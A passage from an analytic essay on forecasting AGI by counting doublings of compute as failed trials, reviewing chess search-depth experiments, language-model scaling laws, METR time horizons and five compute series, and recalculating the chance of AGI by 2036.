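Treating equal amounts of computation as trials also gives an odd result after repeated failure. Once n is much larger than b, the next doubling adds another n trials, so its chance of success is about n/(n + n), or one half, however many doublings have already failed. Davidson makes the same point about researcher-years. After 1,000 years of exponentially growing effort without AGI, a forecaster who treated equal amounts as trials would be as confident as ever that AGI would arrive in the next year. With percentage steps, the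 chance for the next doubling is 1/(b + n + 1), which keeps falling as failures accumulate.

These are good reasons to express ignorance in percentages. They don't show that progress has actually come in equal steps.

### Chess ratings and search speed

Chess has the longest record of how extra computation affects performance. Programmers measure playing strength in Elo points. Counting a draw as half a win, a player rated 100 points above an opponent should score about 64%, and a player with a 200-point advantage should score about 76%.

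In the early 1980s Ken Thompson tested Belle, the chess machine he built with Joe Condon, by having versions of it play each other, with one searching a half-move deeper. The deeper version gained an average of 246 rating points in his first experiment and 217 in his second. In the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005), he recalled that each doubling of speed was worth about 100 points. This fits the first experiment, since searching a half-move deeper took about two and a half doublings.

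Other programmers got similar results. The program Zugzwang gained an average of 109 points per doubling over nine doublings, with no sign of a decline. But Heinz (2000), in *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess*, argued that none of these experiments included enough games. By his formula, a 15–5 result in one of Ken Thompson's 20-game matches is compatible with a true advantage of 40 to 480 points.

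Heinz therefore played 1,050 to 3,000 games per match with Fritz 6, a leading commercial program. The last column below applies the rating formula to his wins and losses, leaving out draws.

| Search depths in half-moves | Deeper version's score | Rating gain | Gain without draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 against 5 | 71% | 159 | 250 |
| 7 against 6 | 73% | 169 | 301 |
| 8 against 7 | 69% | 137 | 257 |
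| 9 against 8 | 66% | 118 | 240 |
| 10 against 9 | 66% | 112 | 243 |
| 11 against 10 | 64% | 101 | 231 |
| 12 against 11 | 62% | 84 | 191 |

The usual rating gain halves between the second row and the last, and the difference between shallow and deep searches is statistically significant. But the share of drawn games rose from 31% to 52%, and excluding draws, the gain falls by only about a third. Adam Hair described the same effect in a chess programming forum post, *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* How much returns diminish therefore depends partly on the scale used to measure them.

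Modern programs show a steeper decline. Hippke found that a doubling of computation was worth about 300 points at very low speeds but only about 30 after roughly ten more doublings. Uri Blass wrote in *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo* (2026) that the best programs now gain almost nothing from doubled speed, though he gave no measurements. Chess programs eventually run out of mistakes to correct, but only well above human level, so this limit may not apply to a forecast of when AI reaches human level.

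### Five fields with measured returns

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) made the most systematic comparison outside machine learning. They collected records of performance and computing power in two games and three practical fields, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power.

| Field | Gain per tenfold increase | Gain per doubling | Variation explained | Data points |
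|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 73 | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 74 | 49% | 104 |
| Temperature three days ahead | 0.33°F less error | 0.10°F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 2.0 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration at BP | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 13 | 85% | 33 |

In each field, steady improvement took exponentially more computation. In weather forecasting, for example, this can happen because models divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving each block's length, width and height requires about eight times as much calculation.

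The evidence is uneven. Thompson and colleagues read roughly 200 papers on protein folding but could extract computing figures for only five systems. They had planned to study four oil companies but dropped three because the data were sparse or doubtful. Their estimate for BP, 43 percentage points per tenfold increase in computing power, makes sense only alongside their estimate that drilling became 14 points harder each year as the easy wells ran out. BP's computing power grew 200,000-fold, which would otherwise have added well over 200 points to a success rate that can't exceed 100%.

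When two quantities both rise steadily over time, one can also easily explain a high share of the variation in the other, whether or not it causes it. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on engineers' tests, such as letting a one-hour weather calculation run for two hours to see whether the forecast improves. They also attribute to computing power the gains from algorithm changes needed to use it. This helps explain why they attribute only 12% of the variation in chess to other causes, while Hippke attributed at least half of recent gains to better programming.

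The records also don't determine the exact shape of the curve. When Thompson and colleagues assumed that each doubling of computation improves performance by a fixed percentage instead of a fixed number of points, the fit was about as good.

### Scaling laws for language models

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and others, then at OpenAI, found a similar regularity in how well language models predict text. If developers divide compute well between model size and training text, the loss follows the formula

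L = (C₀/C)^0.05

where C is the training compute and C₀ is a constant. Doubling C multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, or 0.966, which is a 3.4% reduction. For example, one doubling lowers a loss of 2.00 to 1.93 and raises the typical probability of the correct next token from 13.5% to 14.5%. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase in compute, lower the loss to 1.41 and raise that probability to 24%.

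The later formula by Hoffmann and colleagues also includes a minimum loss, which they estimated at 1.69. Under their fitted formula, doubling Chinchilla's compute lowers its loss from about 1.94 to 1.91. Each doubling removes roughly a tenth of the loss above the minimum, provided there is enough new text. This formula and the 2020 one both describe small models well, but their predictions can differ greatly after many doublings. Starting from Chinchilla's loss, twenty doublings would halve it under the 2020 formula, while under Hoffmann's it would stay above 1.69.

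OpenAI's loss record for 2026 can't settle the matter without compute figures for each model.

### Capability scores and compute

The capability scale that Ho and colleagues built from 38 tests measures what a model can do more directly than loss does. They estimated that capability rises by 0.168 units for each unit of ln F, or 0.116 units per doubling of training compute. GPT-5 scored about 0.6 units higher than GPT-4.5, a gain equivalent to about five doublings with unchanged methods. But they assumed that every doubling adds the same amount, so their estimate doesn't test whether this is true.

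A rough test is to compare models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way. On Epoch AI's version of the scale, which has larger units, Llama 3.1 scores 115 with 8 billion parameters, 125 with 70 billion and 129 with 405 billion. Meta trained all three on the same text, so compute rose in proportion to size. The gain per doubling of compute was 3.2 points between the two smaller models and 1.4 between the two larger ones. In the Qwen2.5-Coder family, the gain per doubling fell from 4.9 points between the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models to 2.6 between the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models. The scores are uncertain by several points, so this is only weak evidence of diminishing returns.

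At the frontier, however, the gain per doubling appears to have increased. Epoch AI reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason before answering. If training compute grew by about two doublings a year in both cases, each doubling came with about 7 points instead of 3. The difference reflects a new method and computation outside pretraining, so the past gain per doubling depended partly on the methods in use.

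### Compute and the length of tasks

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes a more ambitious attempt to relate compute to ability. It uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of software task that an AI agent completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. This horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

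Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms. F is an unknown function, and E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. The positive constants β and λ describe how quickly ideas become harder to find and how much experiments help.

Dividing the second equation by A gives A's growth rate, which can stay constant only if A grows at λ/β times the rate of E. If experiments and training runs grow at the same rate, effective compute (A × C) grows at 1 + λ/β times the rate of C. The time horizon and compute have both grown at constant rates, so F must be a power law, and each doubling of effective compute multiplies the time horizon by the same factor. Each time OpenAI's research compute doubled, the time horizon also roughly doubled.

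Two straight trends over a few years are weak support, since many other mathematical models would fit them. So Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, mostly inferring their time horizons from other tests. One shared slope explained 91% of the variation that remained after they allowed for differences between families and tests. The gains levelled off for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained them on no more text than the small ones. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 95%, but they don't consider the evidence decisive.

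The model also assumes that compute, not research labour, limits algorithmic progress, so AI researchers would be unable to speed up progress without more compute. On that assumption, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of the time horizon. Using OpenAI's spending projections, which slow after about 2028, Whitfill and colleagues forecast that AI will complete month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

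### From a smooth curve to a chance of AGI

Doublings that bring equal gains on a rating scale can still differ in how much they improve the chance of reaching a goal. Suppose a chess program gains 73 points with each doubling and has to beat Kasparov, rated 2,850. Going from 1,500 to 1,573 leaves its expected score against him below 0.1%, while going from 2,800 to 2,873 raises it from 43% to 53%. Deep Blue's designers expected about 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed, and were able to plan their hardware accordingly because they knew which rating they needed.

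Nobody knows the equivalent level for AGI, and the available scales don't show it. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks doubles the time horizon, and so does going from one month of work to two, but the second step is about 10,000 times larger in minutes. A forecaster who gives both steps the same chance of reaching AGI is making a judgment about where AGI lies that measurements of the time horizon can't provide.

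Thresholds can make steady progress look sudden. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An agent that fails at 2% of steps completes the task 13% of the time. Halving the failure rate raises the completion rate to 37%, and halving it again gives 61%. AGI has to do virtually any cognitive task, so its arrival also depends on the last ability to reach human level. Davidson illustrates this with Laplace's rule, treating each year as a trial and assuming that each missing requirement has gone unmet for 64 years. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 20% if one requirement is left, but 0.8% if there are three independent ones.

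Returns could instead rise, for example if more capable systems help with AI research. We can test how much this matters by letting each doubling count for slightly more or fewer trials than the one before. The table keeps Davidson's exchange-rate assumptions, including a 50% chance of AGI after 91 doublings from $1 of compute in 1956.

| Trials in each doubling, compared with the one before | AGI by 2036, $100 million | AGI by 2036, $100 billion |
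|---|---|---|
| 5% fewer | 1.1% | 1.6% |
| The same | 7% | 12% |
| 5% more | 11% | 24% |
| 10% more | 8% | 22% |
| 20% more | 2% | 12% |
| Twice as many | Below 0.1% | Below 0.1% |

Slightly rising returns increase the forecast because early failures then count for less. Steeply rising returns reduce it because almost all the chance of success then lies near the 91st doubling, and the record reaches only the 70th or 80th by 2036. The last row is equivalent to counting equal amounts of FLOP.

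A 5% change per doubling is hard to detect. The rating gains in Heinz's chess matches shrank by about that much per doubling, and he needed thousands of games to establish that they were shrinking at all.

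## Which compute series to count, and what each gives in 2026

In March 1998 Robin Hanson asked Hans Moravec whose computer he meant when he tied AI progress to computing power. If progress depends on the typical researcher's machine, Hanson wrote, funders could speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it depends on the largest machine, Moravec needed to say how large that machine was between 1960 and 1990.

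Moravec first answered that moving all the equipment to 1% of sites would have cost the field 90% of its funding. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's own logic, this would still have been a good bargain, because spending a tenth of the money on a hundredth of the researchers gives each of them ten times as much. Moravec then offered his toy model of a thousand researchers, in which the price of computing halves every year and AI needs a 100-million-MIPS machine. The table adds the field's total computing power to his four scenarios.

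| Researchers | Each one's machine in year 1 | Field's total in year 1 | Year the hardware is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 MIPS | 100,000 MIPS | 20 |
| 500 | 200 MIPS | 100,000 MIPS | 19 |
| 125 | 800 MIPS | 100,000 MIPS | 17 |
| 10 | 10,000 MIPS | 100,000 MIPS | 14 |

Between the first row and the last, the typical machine and the largest machine both gain almost seven doublings, while total computing power and the price of computing stay the same. A forecaster who counts doublings would therefore see almost seven doublings of progress or none, depending on the series. Moravec expected companies to find the best balance between "faster typewriters and more monkeys". Hanson wanted a production function, a formula that gives the rate of successful research for any combination of machines and people. Without that formula, Moravec and Hanson could not settle which measure of computing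 power mattered.

### The price of computing and the typical machine

Counting the falling price of computing makes sense if cheap computers help AI in many ways, such as by putting photographs and text online and making experiments cheaper. Price is also the easiest series to measure over a long period. The amount of computation a dollar buys doubled 37 to 40 times from 1956 to 2020.

It has doubled three or four times since. GPT-3's training cost works out at about 6.5 × 10^16 FLOP per dollar. In 2025 an Nvidia H100, a processor for AI data centres with a top speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s, rented for roughly $2 an hour. If a training run achieves 40% of the top speed, a dollar buys

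10^15 × 0.4 × 3,600 / 2 ≈ 7 × 10^17 FLOP

or eleven times as much as in 2020. Davidson expected a hundredfold improvement by 2036, so prices were falling a little faster than he projected. But a price fall adds trials even if nobody uses the cheaper computing for AI.

Tracking the typical researcher's machine fits Moravec's idea that people find methods by trying them on the computer they have. An IBM 704 did about 12,000 floating-point additions a second in 1956, and a good gaming graphics card did about 13 trillion operations a second in 2020, an increase of 30 doublings. The best gaming card of 2025 adds about three more. Comparing ordinary processors from 1956 and 2020 gives only 22 doublings.

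This series has become hard to define, because a student may have one graphics card while an employee of a large AI company can use thousands of processors. It is also of little use for forecasting. Moravec thought a humanlike machine would need about 10^14 operations per second, which desktop graphics cards reached only in 2025. If earlier machines were too slow to succeed, there are hardly any informative failures to count, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the initial guess.

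### Training runs since 2010

Davidson counts the largest training run, which makes sense if the systems trained with the most compute are the most capable. OpenAI's 2018 survey *AI and Compute* made this series well known. It found a 300,000-fold increase between AlexNet in 2012 and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. That is 18 doublings in five years, or one every 3.4 months.

The pace didn't last. GPT-3 came almost three years after AlphaGo Zero and used only about twice as much compute by OpenAI's counting method. If the record had kept doubling every 3.4 months, it would now be near 10^33 FLOP, at least 100,000 times any plausible figure for 2026.

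Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models*, with data up to May 2024, finds that growth in frontier training compute slowed around 2018 and has been about fourfold a year since. Training compute for notable language models grew faster from 2017, by up to ninefold a year, because it started far below the overall record. After the largest language models caught up in mid-2020, growth in their compute slowed to about fivefold a year.

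Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That was the largest run with a public estimate at the time, using about 1,600 times GPT-3's compute, or 10.6 doublings. It implies that the compute used in the largest runs has grown just over fourfold a year since 2020, in line with the earlier trend.

Most compute figures since then are secret. Ritchie (2026) points out in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a crude compute estimate.

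Data centres give some idea of what was possible. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since xAI opened its Colossus 1 data centre in August 2024. Colossus 1 began with about 100,000 H100s. Running them for 90 days at 40% of top speed gives

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3 × 10^26 FLOP

Four more doublings by December 2026 would bring a 90-day run to 5 × 10^27 FLOP. Developers may not have used a whole site for such a run, so the record probably lies between Grok 4's figure and this one. That range is 11 to 14 doublings above GPT-3. The calculations below use 2 × 10^27 FLOP, or 13 doublings.

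### Davidson's projection for 2036

In Davidson's conservative case, the training compute record rises by 3.3 orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and 2036, to about 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 had covered 3.2 of those by July 2025. The remaining gap is less than half a doubling, well within the error of the estimate, so the record essentially reached the conservative case's 2036 level about eleven years early.

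They did it mainly by spending more. At the 2025 rental price, Grok 4's compute would cost about $700 million, seven times the $100 million that Davidson assumed for 2036. Of the 10.6 doublings in compute since GPT-3, lower prices account for about three and a half and higher spending for the other seven.

Davidson also used an intermediate assumption of $1 billion, both in his weighted forecast and in his projection to 2100. That assumption allows about 14 doublings between 2020 and 2036, and on the middle estimate above, 13 have already happened. His $100 billion case allows 21, so eight are left.

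His formula gave AGI a 7% chance of arriving during the eleven doublings of the conservative case. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the trials in those doublings have failed, and the forecast for 2036 depends on growth that the conservative case left out. When compute grows faster, the trials happen sooner, whether they succeed or fail.

### Frontier models below the record

A 2026 disclosure provides an unusually direct test of the largest-run series. On 4 December, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. That is less than a fifth of the estimate for Grok 4, a 2025 model.

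To advance the frontier in 2026, a model had to beat the best model of 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had the top score on Epoch AI's capabilities index at the end of 2025, with 154, while Grok 4 scored 147. So at least one Claude model was clearly more capable than Grok 4 with less than a fifth of its compute. Such a model adds no trials in Davidson's count, because its compute is more than 160 of his 1% steps below Grok 4's record.

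*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification from McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so that stage would not account for the missing compute. The figure may still leave out compute that helped indirectly, such as running older models to write training data.

The disclosure also doesn't name the models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about the economics of AI training, argues that the largest Claude models may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. He guesses about 3 × 10^26 for Claude Fable 5. He had earlier guessed the same figure for the smaller Opus 4 models, which now looks several times too high. Estimating is difficult partly because a FLOP has no fixed precision. Recent processors can do arithmetic on 8-bit numbers at least twice as fast as on 16-bit ones, so the same number of FLOPs can take different amounts of processor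 time depending on the precision.

Anthropic may also be unusual. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish believes the company trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he doesn't have their figures. Another developer might have needed a record-sized run to reach the same ability.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use a threshold of 10^26 to decide which models count as frontier models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, which would cover more of its own models. Like Davidson, lawmakers chose training compute because they could state it as a single number before anyone had tested the system.

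Kaplan thinks, as 机器之心 reports, that a developer that put no limits on the speed of its research might be able to stay at the frontier without ever training a model on more than 10^26 FLOP. If every developer did so, the training compute record would stop rising and m, the number of future trials, would be zero. Davidson's formula would then give no chance of AGI, however quickly the models improved.

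### All the compute used in research

Compute still matters even if Kaplan is right, because developers use most of it for things other than the final training run. Anthropic's compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Downing (2026), *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Most of that money went to research and development, and less than a third to serving customers.

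At the rental price used above, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million. Half of Anthropic's bill would buy about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, enough for more than thirty such runs in six months. Anthropic uses several kinds of chip, so it probably pays a different price, but even if the estimate is off by a factor of three, its research compute would still be much larger than any one model's.

Some research compute goes to work that AI systems do themselves. Anthropic proposed in September 2026 that developers publish how they allocate compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its reason, quoted in Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026), is that compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Anthropic estimated that AI-driven research used about 12% of its research compute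 in one week of July and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

If Anthropic's weekly research compute in July matched the average for the first half of the year, AI-driven research alone used at least 10^25 FLOP that week. At that rate, it would use the same amount of compute as a 10^26 FLOP training run in about seven weeks. This work adds to the largest-run series only if it leads to a record-sized model.

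The case for counting all research compute is that experiments show which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Labour here includes people and AI systems. Doubling research compute alone makes progress 2^0.45, or 1.37, times as fast, and doubling both compute and labour doubles the rate. METR had attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance. Tadepalli argues that a company has good reason to buy more compute for researchers who become more productive, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

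This is the kind of production function Hanson asked for. Applied to Moravec's last scenario, in which the field keeps its total compute but loses 99% of its researchers, it gives

0.01^0.55 ≈ 0.08

so software progress would fall by 92%. That supports Moravec's doubt that ten researchers could make the necessary discoveries in time. The exponents are only a rough description of AI companies in the 2020s, however, and Tadepalli presents the formula as one of several that would serve his argument.

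Total research compute is hard to measure, partly because it is unclear what counts. One uncertainty listed in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* is how much of DeepMind's computing supports Google's core business instead of frontier AI. It is also debatable whether to count the chips that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Counting every AI chip in the world would include far too much, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025. Adding Google's and Meta's laboratories probably still leaves the total under half, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

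If AI researchers had between 10 and 1,000 hours on a machine like the IBM 704 in 1956, and used between 10 and 100 times GPT-3's compute in 2020, their compute doubled 46 to 56 times over that period. If the whole field now uses three to ten times as much as Anthropic, it has doubled another 9 to 14 times since. These are guesses, but they suggest that before 2020, research compute grew more slowly than the compute used in the largest training run. The largest run's share of the field's compute rose from negligible to substantial.

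### Effective compute

Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the savings from better algorithms. It fits the theory that capability depends on both, and it deals with the 2026 disclosure better than raw compute does. If algorithms become six times as efficient in a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a 10^26 run in mid-2026 is equivalent to a run of about 6 × 10^26 in mid-2025. That is just enough to pass Grok 4, so a capable model with a modest training run can add trials.

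The published rates of algorithmic progress add 5 to 16 doublings to the compute record since 2020, for a total of 16 to 30. Some researchers think the true figure is higher. *My picture of the present in AI* contains a guess that algorithms account for 60% to 80% of AI progress. If the rest comes entirely from training compute doubling twice a year, effective compute doubles five to ten times a year, faster than any of the published rates implies.

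Nobody can measure algorithmic progress for most of AI's history. If better algorithms contributed half as much as cheaper hardware before 2020, they add 18 doublings to the 59 in the compute record. With Davidson's exchange rate between research and compute, they add 48. Neither number has a clear meaning over such a long period, because no program from 1956 could have learned to write an essay, however much compute it had.

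Estimating effective compute also requires knowing what AI can do. Ho and colleagues built their capability scale without assuming any link to training compute, then used it to estimate how much compute each year's methods saved. A forecaster who uses their result is therefore relying on AI's test scores, which Davidson's isolated forecaster is not allowed to see.

The table brings the five series together.

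| Series | What it assumes about progress | Quality of measurement | Doublings, 1956–2020 | Doublings since 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computing | Cheap computing helps in many ways | Good | 37–40 | 3–4 |
| Typical researcher's machine | People discover what their own machines can run | Fair to 1998, poor since | 22–30 | About 3 |
| Largest training run | The largest systems are the most capable | Fair to mid-2025, poor since | 59 | 11–14 |
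| All research compute | Experiments produce better methods | Very poor | 46–56 | 9–14 |
| Effective compute | Compute and algorithms multiply each other | Fair since 2012, very poor before | 77–107 | 16–30 |

### The forecast from the end of 2026

If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, the formula m/(b + n + m) gives the chance that it arrives by the end of 2036. As before, n is the number of failed trials, m is the number of trials from then to the end of 2036, and b is the number of trials that would initially have given even odds of success.

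The first-trial probability determines b, and we have to reset it for each series because a doubling represents a different amount of effort in each. A typical field takes about 16.5 years to double its total research, while the largest AI training run doubled about every 13 months between 1956 and 2020. Using the same first-trial probability for both would imply that a doubling of either brings AGI closer by the same amount. To keep the forecasts comparable, we can start from Davidson's probability of 1/300 for a year of typical research and convert it into each series' unit. That probability gives even odds of AGI after 18 doublings of research.

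For the largest run, Davidson's central exchange rate makes one doubling of research worth five doublings of compute, so b is 91. The first-trial probability for a 1% step is then about 1/6,300. Compute doubled 59 times up to 2020 and about 13 times since, so n is 72.

To estimate m, assume that the price of computing halves every two and a half years, which gives four doublings by 2036. At current prices a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP costs nearly $3 billion, and raising that to $100 billion adds five more. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that the largest developers already plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and that financing is unlikely to stop them soon. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then

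9/(91 + 72 + 9) = 9/172 ≈ 5%

If spending on the largest run stays constant, m is only 4 and the chance is 2.4%. Fourfold growth each year until 2036 would mean 20 doublings. Lower prices would account for four of those, so the last run would cost nearly $200 trillion, more than the world's annual economic output.

For all research compute, the exponents in Greenblatt's formula imply that one doubling of labour has the same effect as 0.55/0.45, or about 1.2, doublings of research compute. This makes b equal to 18 × 1.2, or about 22, and the first-trial probability for a 1% step about 1/1,500. The middle of the estimates above is 51 doublings to 2020 and 12 since, so n is 63.

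For m, assume that research compute doubles once a year. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which is 1.3 doublings. The leading developers can grow faster than chip production for a while by taking a larger share of the chips, but going from a quarter of the world's supply to all of it adds only two doublings. With m at 10, the chance is

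10/(22 + 63 + 10) = 10/95 ≈ 11%

For effective compute, b is again 91, because Davidson's exchange rate already expresses research as an equivalent number of doublings of compute. His conversion gives 107 doublings up to 2020. Since then there have been 13 from the largest run and, at a middle rate of 1.5 a year, nine from algorithms, which brings n to 129. Fifteen more from algorithms by 2036 and nine from compute make m 24, and the chance is

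24/(91 + 129 + 24) = 24/244 ≈ 10%

The next table includes the calendar-year forecast for comparison. The last column gives each version's probability, before any trials, that AGI would not arrive by the end of 2026.

| Unit | b | n | m | AGI by 2036 | No AGI by end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 299 | 70 | 10 | 2.6% | 81% |
| Largest run, $100 billion | 91 | 72 | 9 | 5.2% | 56% |
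| All research compute | 22 | 63 | 10 | 11% | 26% |
| Effective compute | 91 | 129 | 24 | 9.8% | 41% |

The simple average of the four forecasts is 7%. If we start with equal weights and adjust them for the fact that AGI hasn't arrived yet, as Davidson does, the average falls to just under 6%. The research-compute version loses the most weight because it implied a 74% chance that AGI would already have arrived.

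The first-trial probability affects the forecast more than any of the measurements do. Giving research compute the same b as the largest run lowers its forecast from 11% to 6%, while moving its count of past doublings to either end of the estimated range changes the forecast by about one percentage point. The exchange rate of 1.2 applies to companies with thousands of processors per researcher, and there is no reason to think it held in 1956, when researchers struggled to get even an hour of computer time.

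Davidson's full compute estimate, which averaged four methods, was 15%. Updating it with the same methods and a largest run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP gives 9% if spending reaches $100 billion and 4% if spending doesn't grow. The estimate falls because most of the growth he expected over sixteen years happened in the first six, leaving less for the remaining ten.

### Systems short of AGI as equal failures

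All these forecasts count each system so far as a failure and weight every failure equally. The perceptron of 1957 and the strongest models of 2026 both lower the estimated chance that the next doubling will succeed, even though AI changed a great deal between them. On Epoch AI's index, the best score rose from 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 154 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. On Anthropic's version of the same index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179 and an unreleased model from November 2026 scored 186, according to 机器之心.

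If compute had grown exactly as it did but AI had not improved since GPT-4, the largest-run forecast would still be 5.2%. Developers would probably have spent less if AI had stopped improving, so the amount of compute is some indirect evidence of progress, but the formula can't account for that.

The lost information could easily matter more than the choice of series. Suppose that systems as capable as those of 2026 are ten times as likely to exist in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in a world where it doesn't. Odds of 5.2 to 94.8 then become 52 to 94.8, and the chance of AGI by 2036 rises from 5% to 35%. The same evidence raises the effective-compute forecast from 9.8% to 52%. Nobody knows whether ten is the right number, and a count of failures doesn't help us choose it. Davidson intended his readers to make this kind of adjustment themselves, but by 2026 it would account for most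 of the final probability.

With effective compute, the equal scoring counts a discovery that brings AGI closer as evidence that AGI is harder to build. If researchers discover a method that makes training ten times as efficient, the record of effective compute rises by 3.3 doublings. Unless we also expect faster progress in future, those doublings only add failures, and the forecast for 2036 falls slightly, from 9.8% to 9.7%.

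One remedy would be to divide AGI into separate requirements and stop counting a requirement as a failure once a system has met it. In Davidson's example with three requirements, learning that AI had met two of them would raise the chance of AGI by 2036 from 0.8% to 20%, with no change in the number of failed trials.
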